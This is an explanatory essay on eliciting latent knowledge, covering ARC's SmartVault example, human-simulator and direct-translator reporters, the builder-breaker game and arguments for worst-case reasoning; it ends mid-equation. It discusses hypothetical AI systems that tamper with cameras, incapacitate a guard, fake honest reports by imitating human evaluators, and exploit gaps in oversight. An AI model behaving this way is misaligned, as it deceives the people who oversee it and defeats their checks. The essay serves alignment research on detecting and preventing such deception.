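# Can experiments inform worst-case eliciting latent knowledge?

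## The problem: a model that knows more than its labellers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check the answer. "Latent" describes facts that those people cannot observe directly. The name comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making powerful AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem at length for ARC in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The AI system need not have access to any extra data, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a drone streams all its camera and laser-ranging readings to a human operator who cannot interpret the laser readings, so the drone may have a much better idea of the shapes around it.

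ARC worked on an ambitious version of the problem, called worst-case ELK. It wanted a training strategy that yields honest reports however training has shaped the model's internal workings. It judged strategies on paper and rejected a strategy as soon as anyone could describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Researchers disagree about what experiments on real models could add to this approach.

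### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. It has a vast array of sensors and actuators, the moving parts that can stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators to prevent a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system operates them.

The core of that system is a model called the predictor, which takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the outcome is good. The designers train another model to imitate these judgements, and a search procedure then runs through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage scores well. People can follow some sequences from start to finish, but many are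 far too complicated, and people can judge those only by the footage.

The search therefore rewards plans whose footage shows the diamond looking safe. A plan that stops the thief does this, but so does one that lets the thief take the diamond and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or one that feeds the camera a false picture. Plans of the last two kinds may be easier to find.

Christiano and colleagues favour giving the owner independent sensors, such as more cameras, but do not want to rely on them. Extra sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and the owner would have to keep adding cameras while his own security system searches for ways around them. Christiano and colleagues also count a guard who walks into the vault and writes a report as one more sensor, and in the case that worries them most, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

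Christiano and colleagues prefer to start from the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the picture will still show the diamond after a complicated theft, its calculation must have taken account of the tampering, since otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. In this sense the model "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but one of their informal criteria is that a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and helps the model predict well because it does so.

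If people could get at that knowledge, one answer would be enough to reject the plan, even if they didn't understand how the theft worked. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, said in the comments on ARC's announcement of it that the robber may use technology no person could follow, as long as people can still understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

### Predictor, reporter and probe

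The predictor can be pictured as working in two stages, though a real network may not divide so neatly. It first infers what is happening, then turns the result into footage. Christiano and colleagues propose attaching a second output, called the reporter, to the first stage, so that the computation behind the forecast can also be used to answer questions. In this setting, ELK is the problem of training the reporter so that its answers match what the predictor has inferred.

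A probe is the simple kind of reporter that researchers often build in practice. When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher records the activations for many inputs whose correct answers are known and fits a small classifier to them. In the commonest form the classifier is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe outputs "yes" when the activations lie far enough along it. Other methods look for such a direction without labelled answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites this unsupervised work as evidence that a model often contains relevant knowledge before its outputs reliably express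 it.

Christiano and colleagues discuss the most favourable case, in which one neuron represents the model's belief about whether the diamond is in the room. Reading that neuron would be enough, as long as nobody confused it with a neuron that represents whether a person would think the diamond is there. They expect that in the hard cases, a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals, which a linear probe cannot express.

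### The baseline strategy

The most obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer, hoping that it stays honest on the rest. Christiano and colleagues call this the baseline. A weak AI system operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only blatantly. People watch the footage, read the action sequence and answer questions about what happened. The designers train the reporter on these answers, then ask it about the plans of a much stronger system. The reporter might stay honest because the predictor has already had to understand the situation, and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

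*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the story into code. In one of its datasets, the vault is a Python list that starts with a "Diamond" object in it. A few lines of code represent a protector and a few more represent a robber. Three measurements then check the contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond" in the printed description. A trusted set of programs uses only 29 easy templates, which never produce a positive measurement when the diamond is gone. An untrusted set also uses 76 hard templates, and some of its programs pass all three measurements with no diamond in the list. In one program, the protector's code rewrites the functions that report shine and description, and the robber then removes the diamond, leaving a rock of the same hardness.

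The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements well into a classifier for whether the diamond is really there, without true labels for the untrusted programs. Roger and colleagues warn that naive fine-tuning may instead teach the model to predict whether all the measurements look right. Christiano and colleagues had described the same failure in the SmartVault.

### An easy theft and a hidden one

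Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. Given the footage and the actions, either can infer the other variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A person's net is coarser and might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

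One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the values that the predictor has inferred into the person's variables. For example, it finds the point in space that holds the diamond and looks up which of the person's options covers that point. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor, runs the person's own inference on them, and reports what someone who had seen only those things would believe.

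In an easy case, a thief breaks in, takes the diamond off its pedestal in full view of a working camera and leaves. The predictor represents the diamond as being in the street and forecasts footage of a bare pedestal. Asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the direct translator answers "no" because the predictor represents it as outside. The human simulator also answers "no", because a person watching the footage would think the diamond was gone.

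In the hidden theft, the plan includes a step in which the vault's software repeatedly reads one memory location. Christiano and colleagues mention that people might notice such a step without realising that the repeated reads corrupt nearby memory, which opens the way to corrupting the camera. The thief then takes the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor has to trace the corruption through to the camera. It therefore places the diamond outside the vault, and the direct translator answers "no". A person would see a diamond on the screen and some computer activity that looked harmless, so the human simulator answers "yes".

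| | Easy theft | Hidden theft |
|---|---|---|
| Where the predictor places the diamond | Outside the vault | Outside the vault |
| What the footage shows | Bare pedestal | Diamond in place |
| What a person would answer | No | Yes |
| Direct translator's answer | No | No |
| Human simulator's answer | No | Yes |

A search procedure that used the human simulator to check its plans would let the hidden theft through. Adding blatant tampering to the training data does not help, because the human simulator answers correctly in those cases. If the plan openly includes hanging a photograph in front of the lens, a person reading the plan knows that the footage is worthless, and the simulator predicts that person's answer.

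### Why the two reporters have the same training loss

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers depart from the labels. Write x for a situation and q for a question. Let H(x, q) be the answer a person would give, and T(x, q) the answer that follows from what the predictor has worked out. The simplest loss for a reporter r over n training examples is the share of answers that differ from the label y:

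L(r) = (1/n) · Σ [r(xᵢ, qᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

The labels come from people, so yᵢ = H(xᵢ, qᵢ) for every example, and the human simulator, which computes H, has zero loss. The designers have also restricted the training set to situations that people judge correctly. If the predictor also understands these situations, H and T agree on all of them, so the direct translator has zero loss too. Adding another million easy thefts would not change either loss, because H and T would agree on those as well.

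The choice between the two then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would find. The direct translator has the advantage of reusing work the predictor has already done, but the translation gets longer as the predictor's model of the world diverges from the human one.

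They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while the people in this toy world know only large objects and roughly how these behave. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for every object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator needs only the people's rules of thumb, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be the simpler of the two, and a training procedure that favours simple solutions would then tend to produce it instead of the direct translator.

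Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of the result. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. They suppose that the evaluator, a person or another checking mechanism, makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it. A training strategy that is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training may then produce one that imitates the evaluator. In their example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict are both optimal in training, but they give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

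The words "may" and "indifferent" limit what this proves. The theorem does not estimate how likely the bad outcome is, and it leaves room for a strategy with a built-in preference for the honest system. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This assumption removes the problem Christiano and colleagues concentrate on, the mismatch between the predictor's picture of the world and the human one.

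### Labelling errors

So far the labels have been perfect, and the human simulator and the direct translator have had the same loss. Suppose now that a training set of 10,000 examples includes five hidden thefts, and that the camera fools the labellers each time. The human simulator gives the same wrong answers as the labellers, so its loss stays at zero. The direct translator answers all five correctly and gets a loss of 0.0005. Training now favours the human simulator, even though we want the direct translator.

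Only predictable errors have this effect. If a labeller occasionally presses the wrong button at random, neither reporter can foresee the error, and it penalises both equally. Friedl and colleagues make this distinction in their proofs. When systems can learn to anticipate the evaluator's mistakes, every system that performs optimally in training imitates the evaluator, whereas the incentive to be honest may survive if the mistakes are random.

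Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treat errors as the lesser difficulty, and they think there are promising ways to reduce them. Designers could penalise an answer only where a person is confident that it is wrong, train a second AI system to point out how a labeller might have been fooled, or recheck the few examples that most influence what the reporter learns. A strategy that favoured the direct translator on perfect labels would also still work if errors were rare enough. If it needed only 10,000 examples, for instance, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. By their account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier described essentially the same failure, put more weight on data quality. Christiano and colleagues see this as a different bet about which part of the problem to attack first, and they start elsewhere because the two reporters would do equally well even on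 flawless labels.

### What a test would have to tell apart

To test whether a reporter is honest, an experimenter needs to know the right answers. The direct translator and the human simulator score the same on questions people can answer, and she has no way to score them on the rest. Roger and colleagues try to get around this by generating programs themselves, so that they know facts about the programs that they can withhold from the training procedure. It is debatable whether a program whose author knows the truth can stand in for a theft that nobody understands. It is also unclear what a test on a real model could show if the two reporters agree wherever people can check.

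## The builder-breaker game and what it accepts as a counterexample

ARC avoided the difficulty by testing strategies on paper, in what Christiano and colleagues describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker invents a situation in which that training would fail. One researcher can play both parts. Nobody has to find out whether the diamond is still in the vault, because the breaker decides what is true in the invented situation.

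### The five steps

A round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. It includes an account of how the predictor reasons.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should ideally produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce there instead.
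5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

The hidden theft example was one round of this game. The builder's strategy was the baseline, which trains the reporter on questions that people can answer. In the breaker's test case, the predictor and the people reasoned with different Bayes nets. The builder hoped that training would produce the direct translator, but the breaker replied that it could produce the human simulator instead, because both have the same training loss.

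In the fifth step, the builder may ask the breaker to fill in more of the scenario, then look for a contradiction in the details. The builder may also argue that the strategy would produce the good reporter. If either argument works, the breaker has to find another test case. If neither does, the builder needs a new strategy. Before trying one, though, Christiano and colleagues often return to the third step and let the builder improve the desired reporter, sometimes with an idea taken from the bad one.

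The breaker only has to argue that training could produce the bad reporter. For the baseline strategy, it was enough that gradient descent might find the human simulator.

Most rounds start with a loose idea that could become many different strategies, such as labelling only the examples that people feel sure about. The breaker first looks for a test case that defeats all of them. If that proves difficult, the builder commits to more details, which makes the breaker's job easier. Neither player has to write everything out, but either should be able to do so on request, just as mathematicians write informal proofs that they expect someone could formalise. If Christiano and colleagues could not make a vague counterexample precise, they would take this as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

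The game can end with a strategy that nobody manages to break, which is then ready for testing in practice. It can also end with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, which would make Christiano and colleagues doubt their intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

### A round on complexity

Since the human simulator and the direct translator do equally well on the training data, the builder can try to separate them by something other than their answers. One idea is to add a penalty for complexity, so that training minimises

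L(r) + λ · C(r)

Here L(r) is the reporter's loss on the training questions, C(r) measures the reporter's complexity, and λ sets how much complexity matters. Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode sets C(r) to the sum of the reporter's squared weights and λ to 0.1. Both reporters have a loss of zero, so training should produce the less complex one.

The builder expects the direct translator to be simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world, including how its concepts relate to one another, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. The builder can increase this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. A translator for that question needs only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs the whole human model to answer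 it well.

The breaker responds with a test case in which the predictor is very large. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it doesn't change, but the translator becomes more complex because it has more to translate. Suppose the simulator scores 10 on the complexity measure, and the translator scores 2 with a small predictor and 20 with a huge one. With λ at 0.1, the simulator's total is 1 in both cases, while the translator's rises from 0.2 to 2, so training on the huge predictor would favour the simulator.

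Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that models the world in low-level physics and a reporter that has to report how many people are in a room. If the predictor describes the room as rigid bodies, the translation is fairly short. It may get longer if the predictor uses molecules, then atoms, then fields. They concede that the example isn't particularly realistic and can't be extended forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They keep the counterexample because other mismatches between the two pictures of the world could also lengthen the translation. In their view, the inner workings of existing deep learning models already look complicated enough for translation to be quite complex.

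### A round on computation time

The builder can instead penalise or cap computation time. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to run inference across the whole human model, whereas the direct translator seems able to look up what the predictor has already computed.

The breaker can try the large predictor again. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to consult a great many of them to answer almost any question, which could be slow even if each node takes very little work. The breaker would win the round if the simulator always took the same time, but the simulator does inference as well as it can and could spend a great deal of computation on hard problems. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow with the predictor's size.

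The breaker therefore needs a world where the inference problems in training are easy. For example, if the simulator could solve the human Bayes net exactly, it would need only a fixed amount of computation, and a sufficiently large predictor would again make the translator slower than the simulator. The builder has a good reply under the fifth step: exact inference is implausible, because the real world contains problems that no feasible amount of computation can solve. An encrypted message is an extreme case, since inferring the original text would be prohibitively difficult for the AI system.

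The breaker can fall back on the weaker claim that the simulator may not need to solve any problems of that kind to get a perfect score in training. Encrypted messages might be too hard for the translator as well, so adding some to the training set wouldn't separate it from the simulator. To win, the builder would need training questions that are hard for the simulator but quick for a reporter that can read the predictor's conclusions. The builder would also have to show that no other change to the simulator would save even more time.

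Christiano and colleagues had no such set of questions but couldn't rule one out. They considered this counterexample much more hopeful for the builder than the earlier ones and left the idea open for further research. So a round does not always produce a clear winner, and a counterexample can count against a strategy that might still be repaired.

ARC later held a contest in which outsiders could act as builders. Its *ELK prize results* include proposals to penalise the reporter for depending on too many parts of the predictor and to require it to be continuous, so that a small change in its input cannot suddenly change its answer. Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to define causal interventions.

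### The Game of Life as a test case

The SmartVault story is imprecise, and a breaker could hide a mistake in it. To check that their argument holds when spelled out, Christiano and colleagues work through the Game of Life example in full. Its physics consists of three rules. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000.

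The predictor has learned the true rules. It begins with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. It forecasts by picking one of the remaining histories at random according to these probabilities and reading off the counts.

People use the same procedure on histories made of objects. They know of an "A", which has four cells and stays still, and a "D", which has five cells and moves diagonally. They put confusing patterns into the catch-all categories "active" and "stable". They also have only a rough idea of how objects arise, believing, for instance, that something active decays into an A on 5% of steps and emits a D on 2%.

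Now someone asks for the probability that a D is at a certain place at a certain time. Write P(h) for the probability that the predictor gives to a history h. The direct translator stores the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D and computes

T = Σ P(h) · [h contains that pattern at that place and time]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The human simulator works out which counts people would see in each history, then asks what people would conclude from them:

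H = Σ P(h) · Q(D at that place and time | counts in h)

Q is the probability a person would assign after seeing those counts. Suppose the predictor is certain that an unfamiliar arrangement of cells is producing counts that people would associate with a D. Then T is 0, while H might be 0.95.

The earlier comparison of the two reporters' sizes depends on these calculations. Christiano and colleagues assume that the remaining steps are simple. If they are, the simulator can be the simpler reporter once the objects are large enough, as the breaker claimed in the round on complexity.

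They make a similar argument about time. The translator has to match every cell in a pattern, while the simulator has to check object histories against the counts. If people's observations get coarser as the objects grow, that check also takes relatively little computation. But the calculation includes only the time needed to check one history, not the number of histories the simulator has to go through. It therefore does less to settle the round on computation time, where the main issue was the difficulty of inference.

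The Game of Life is not a realistic setting for an AI system like the SmartVault's, so the test case is relevant to the SmartVault by analogy. Its advantage is that the right answer is always clear. Christiano and colleagues have no general account of what it means to translate one model of the world into another, but in the Game of Life a D is a definite pattern of cells, and a reporter is wrong if it reports a D where the predictor has none.

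### What the breaker has to show

A reporter will sometimes give wrong answers simply because the predictor is mistaken, and the breaker gets no credit for describing those. Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to argue that the model gave a clearly bad answer despite knowing better, which comes down to three conditions:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
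- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should concern something concrete that people can easily grasp, and the situation should be a central example rather than a borderline one.
- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The clearest case is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The hidden theft meets all of these conditions. The predictor can forecast what people would say about diamonds and rooms, so it has the information needed to understand the question. The diamond is clearly somewhere else. The predictor had to work out that someone had tampered with the camera to forecast the footage.

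Changing the theft slightly can invalidate the counterexample. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly robbed the vault. If someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, the honest answer is much less clear, and Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside. They also set aside cases that depend on outdated concepts. For example, if people believe that a vapour called miasma causes flu, while the AI system knows about viruses, the people's concept of miasma is too vague for any answer about it to be a definite failure.

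The reporter also doesn't have to reveal everything strange that happens. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have affected one of his neurons. They would accept "randomness" as an explanation, because Alice had no better one in mind. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine makes Bob say "Paris", the reporter would be wrong to say that he learned it at school, because Alice does have that ordinary explanation in mind and it is false.

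These conditions still depend on judgement, since nobody has a formal definition of what a model knows. A builder could concede that a counterexample satisfies every informal test and still argue that the model did not know better. Christiano and colleagues accept this because the strategies so far have failed in ways that are hard to dispute. They would regard a strategy whose only failures were debatable as significant progress.

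### Conceivable, plausible and likely

A single counterexample is enough, but it must be plausible, which in ARC's sense means consistent with itself and with what people know about the world. A scenario that somebody can describe is conceivable, but it may not be plausible. The breaker doesn't have to show that people expect the scenario to happen, so the builder gains nothing by showing that it is unlikely.

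Christiano and colleagues apply this to their own main test case. They expect a real predictor to be a messy mix of heuristics, deduction and methods that nobody has thought of, rather than inference in one large Bayes net. But a predictor that used only a Bayes net would be logically consistent and physically possible, so the strategy must work for it "regardless of how likely that is". Cotra made the same point to a reader who doubted that people reason with Bayes nets. She answered that alignment should not fail even in a world where the beings whose values mattered did reason that way.

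| Scenario | Plausible in ARC's sense? | Likely? | Can it defeat a strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system simulates every atom in the world, including those in its own computer | No | No | No |
| A predictor reasons entirely by inference in one Bayes net | Yes | No | Yes |
| A messy predictor does some of its reasoning in a similar way | Yes | Fairly | Yes |

The bad reporter must also be credible. A reporter could answer correctly in every year except 2022, when it answers "banana" to every question. If the training data contained nothing from 2022, this reporter would have a perfect score. Christiano and colleagues exclude such reporters because they think realistic regularisation, the usual methods for steering training away from needlessly odd solutions, would prevent them.

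So the loose version of the rule wrongly accepts contradictory worlds, reporters that ordinary training would avoid, and answers whose wrongness is debatable. It rightly accepts test cases that both players consider very improbable, if those cases meet the other conditions. The unfair advantage it gives the breaker is fairly small in practice, because the builder has to find the contradiction.

Another of ARC's rounds illustrates this burden. The builder suggests using AI assistants to help people do science until they understand everything the predictor does. The breaker replies that teaching people this way might take far more computation than training the predictor did. The builder could answer this objection by proving that people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, but Christiano and colleagues don't see how to prove it. Each time the builder asked whether people could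 learn some feature of the world by a certain method, the breaker could just say no, and it is hard to find a contradiction in that answer.

If a simplified test case leaves out something important, such as a feature of how people learn, the builder can also point this out and demand a test case that includes it. The builder has to name what is missing, not just say that the scenario is unrealistic.

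Demski describes a less strict version of the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He agrees that ARC's worst-case rules allow any counterexample, "no matter how improbable". But a builder could instead claim only that a plan will probably work, and could then dismiss a counterexample by stating an assumption that makes it improbable. The breaker could attack the assumption, or argue that many similar counterexamples are together too probable to ignore.

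A commenter on Demski's essay thinks that the game leads people astray. In his example, developers train a network on ordinary data and then reward it for approaching a diamond. He conjectures that the reward will strengthen the network's concept of a diamond without leading the network to model the process that gives the reward. A breaker would say that the network might model that process, and the players would abandon a simple method for a convoluted one to avoid a speculative danger. The commenter would rather find out which training conditions produce the danger, and he believes that experiments could reduce the uncertainty now. Demski answered that a builder is free to make that argument, and that the problem may be how people weigh counterexamples. His reply fits the probabilistic game better than ARC's, where a counterexample still counts even if evidence shows that the network will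 probably learn the right concept.

### A story that failed and came back

Christiano had described essentially the same method earlier in 2021, and in one of his examples the breaker's story fails because it is impossible. The breaker in that example is attacking a strategy called imitative generalisation. Ordinary training searches for any model that predicts the data well, whereas imitative generalisation searches for one that a person can understand. It scores a model on how plausible the person finds it and how well it helps them predict the data. The hope is that someone who can use the model to predict a video can also use it to tell whether a hacker is controlling the camera.

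In Christiano's story, the best model describes the world atom by atom. It predicts the video by simulating the atoms, including those in the computer that stores the recording, and reading the data off them. To learn about a robbery from this model, a person would also need to know which arrangements of atoms count as a robber or a diamond. Adding those facts would make the model more complicated, and so lower its prior probability, without improving its predictions of the video. The search therefore favors a model without them, and the person gets excellent predictions but has no way to ask about the robbery.

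Christiano found that the story contradicts itself. The computer would have to run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself, which is impossible. The builder therefore wins. Under a rule that admitted every conceivable scenario, the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

The counterexample could be repaired by dropping the complete simulation, which had caused the contradiction but wasn't needed for the strategy to fail. An AI that can't simulate every atom has to reason about some parts of the world in a rougher, higher-level way. Its concepts could still be more detailed than ours, or alien to us, and the search would again have no reason to include the facts that connect them to robbers and diamonds. Christiano allowed that further refinement might turn up other inconsistencies, but he thought the repaired story could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the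 strategy.

He admitted that the story was exotic and said he included it partly to show how far he would stretch the word "plausible". A story can be quite strange as long as it doesn't contradict a clear fact about reality that he would be willing to rely on and state as an assumption.

### How much judgement the word "plausible" needs

Christiano concedes that his definition of a plausible failure story is "pretty vague". He compares his method with ordinary computer science, where researchers also look for the worst case. Someone studying an algorithm for searching networks might propose, as a hard case, a network of two dense clusters joined by only two links. That description is also loose, but the researcher could list every point and link if asked. No one could fill in every detail of a story about the world, because too much is happening in it. Christiano accepts that the computer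 scientist therefore has a firmer idea of what counts as a hard case.

One reader objected that there will always be some circumstance the designers of a training method didn't consider, and the model may have learned a rule of thumb that works everywhere except there. It isn't clear why a breaker couldn't win every time by giving this same answer to every proposal. Christiano replied that he starts with roughly this story, then asks what the model has learned, why it does well in training and what makes it do harm in the new circumstance. Sometimes the answers contradict each other and he drops the story, but other times he fills in enough details to be fairly convinced that the rest could be filled in too.

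He can't keep adding detail until every parameter of a model is specified, so he checks a limited number of points and accepts the story if it still holds up. He agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion, but he argues that the details that matter can often be made exact. For example, if a story involves an AI system that reasons by logical deduction, he can specify its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs, then show in a toy setting how this leads to a bad outcome. The Game of Life test case later made the two reporters concrete in much the same way.

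Christiano also points to the early years of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned them into formal definitions of security. He sees the search for a plausible failure story as a similar stage, although most of theoretical computer science passes through it quickly. The reader accepted much of this but was still unsure which stories Christiano would allow, and doubted his own ability to apply the method.

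## Reasons for judging a strategy by its worst case

Under ARC's rule, the builder may have to give up a method that would have worked in practice, because a single improbable scenario is enough to defeat it. Christiano and colleagues give four arguments for accepting this drawback. The arguments have different premises, so someone can reject one and still accept the others.

### A method may fail soon after human level

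The argument about timing has four premises:

1. A method may depend on something that is true only of fairly weak AI systems, such as their inability to outsmart the people who check them.
2. AI systems may overtake people quickly in the areas that matter.
3. Until the danger is close, researchers may get no clear warning that the method will fail and may find the failure hard to study.
4. By then they may have too little time left to develop a replacement.

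If all of these hold, researchers should look in advance for a strategy that keeps working however far developers scale up their models.

ELK further supports the premise about missing warnings. A human simulator would pass every test while the plans for the vault were simple, and once the plans became too subtle for people to follow, nobody could see the simulator's mistakes.

Some people doubt the premise about speed. In a later debate, one commenter argued that AI progress has been smooth and that developers learn from each misaligned model, as engineers learn from a fallen bridge. This reply works for failures that people notice, but developers could miss a hidden theft because the camera would still show the diamond.

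Even if every premise is true, the argument supports a weaker rule than ARC's. A strategy that worked at every scale for the kinds of network people actually train would be enough, even if it failed for some other conceivable predictor.

### Simple cases are quicker to reason about

A worst-case rule also makes research faster. A strategy that has to work in every possible world has to work in very simple imaginary ones, so the breaker can choose a world that is easy to analyse. Christiano adds that it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to describe how it behaves in practice. Christiano and colleagues say they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one.

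Theoretical computer scientists also often find the worst case easier to analyze than the average case. They can show that a sorting algorithm is sometimes slow by finding one list that it sorts slowly, but to work out its average speed they need a probability for every list it might receive. An average-case analysis of ELK would need a probability for every way a future predictor might reason, which nobody has.

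Theoretical analysis can therefore reject strategies with little effort, but it does much less to establish that a surviving strategy works. Christiano expected that practical work on even a very good algorithm would eventually far exceed the theoretical work that produced it. Theorists might show, for example, that training an honest model takes only a limited amount of extra resources, but experimenters would still have to measure whether it takes 1.01 times as many resources or 101 times as many.

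### A stricter target narrows the search

Write S(θ, w) for how well a training strategy θ does in a world w, and p(w) for the probability of that world. Then

min S(θ, w) ≤ Σ p(w) · S(θ, w)

A strategy's score in its worst world is never higher than its average score. A strategy that is good enough in the worst world is therefore good enough on average, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose strategy A scores 1 in 99 of 100 equally likely worlds and 0 in the other, while strategy B scores 0.8 in all of them. A has the higher average, 0.99 against 0.8, but only B passes a worst-case test that requires 0.75. Fewer strategies pass such a test than pass an average-case test with the same threshold, so the builder has fewer to consider.

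Rejecting a strategy because of its worst case helps if the builder learns from the rejection where to look next. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 90 and 17 notices nothing, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives an answer that doesn't match the operator's label.

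The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that reasons as well as it can using human concepts. It checks all hundred vulnerabilities and gets the label right, but it will miss an attack that relies on physics people don't know. The builder then tries to improve people's understanding, first with AI assistants and then with imitative generalisation, and the breaker finds a counterexample each time. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data will not be enough and that the builder also needs a way to make training favour the direct translator. An experimenter who tried the trusted operator on a real model might have seen the reporter improve and kept collecting the same kind of data.

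Requiring strategies to work in the worst case narrows the search usefully only if some strategy can meet that standard. Christiano and colleagues include this condition in their argument, so the argument cannot be used against someone who thinks worst-case ELK is impossible.

### Early models are too weak to show the problem

The hidden theft requires a predictor that understands something its labellers don't. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought current models were too weak for researchers to test many problems of this kind, whereas a breaker could describe a strong model. They also worried that there might be little time between when experiments become straightforward and when people urgently need a solution. This argument depends more on the date than the other three do.

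### Shlegeris's separate reasons

Other people assume the worst case for reasons that ARC doesn't emphasise. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists several and warns that people conflate them. Each reason calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason to assume the worst | Reply to "that is far-fetched" | Does it apply to ELK? |
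|---|---|---|
| Something is searching for the failure | The action is unusual, but the search favours actions like it | Yes, when a planner searches for plans that the reporter approves |
| Most of the available options are bad | The situation really is this bad, so let's argue about the proportions | Unclear, because nobody knows how often training produces a human simulator |
| A solution should depend on as few assumptions as possible | Perhaps, but a solution to this case should work whatever the facts turn out to be | Yes, and it is closest to ARC's own reasoning |
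| Effort matters most in worlds that are worse than expected | Agreed, but work on those worlds does the most good | Partly, depending on how hard the problem is |
| Many unlikely failures could each cause disaster | Each one is unlikely, but people should still try to prevent them all | Weakly, because ARC treats one counterexample as enough |

Shlegeris also mentions Ryan Greenblatt's point that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. This applies to almost any project, so it doesn't favour ARC's rule in particular. Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that people should separate the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases where they do. ARC's arguments mostly concern the second question, since its test cases needn't be likely.

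The confusion that Shlegeris noticed in his own thinking matters a great deal for ELK. A misaligned AI system may look for any gap in its developers' defences, so closing most of the gaps achieves little. Gradient descent isn't trying to harm anyone, so if it could produce a dangerous model, the important question is how often it would.

The SmartVault involves both chance and adversarial search. Gradient descent chooses the reporter, and if one training run in 100 produces a human simulator, an owner who trains one reporter has a 1% chance of getting one. The planner then searches for action sequences that look good and that the reporter approves. Suppose the reporter is honest in general but wrong about one plan in a million. A randomly chosen plan would almost certainly avoid this error, but a planner that examines ten million plans will find about ten that fool the reporter, and some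 of these may score better than every plan that doesn't. This gives the owner a strong reason to demand a reporter with almost no exploitable errors, but it doesn't by itself show that a training strategy is useless if it sometimes produces a bad reporter.

ARC's rule needs the separate argument that a solution should depend on as few assumptions as possible. Shlegeris compares this with cryptography, where people assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody is listening, because a method that works under that assumption also works without it. ARC similarly assumes the worst case about how the predictor reasons. A builder who assumes something about real networks has to say so, and the strategy is then only as reliable as that assumption.

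The argument about where effort matters most is less favourable to an extreme worst case. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success P is a logistic function of the difference between alignment progress a and the difficulty of the problem d:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

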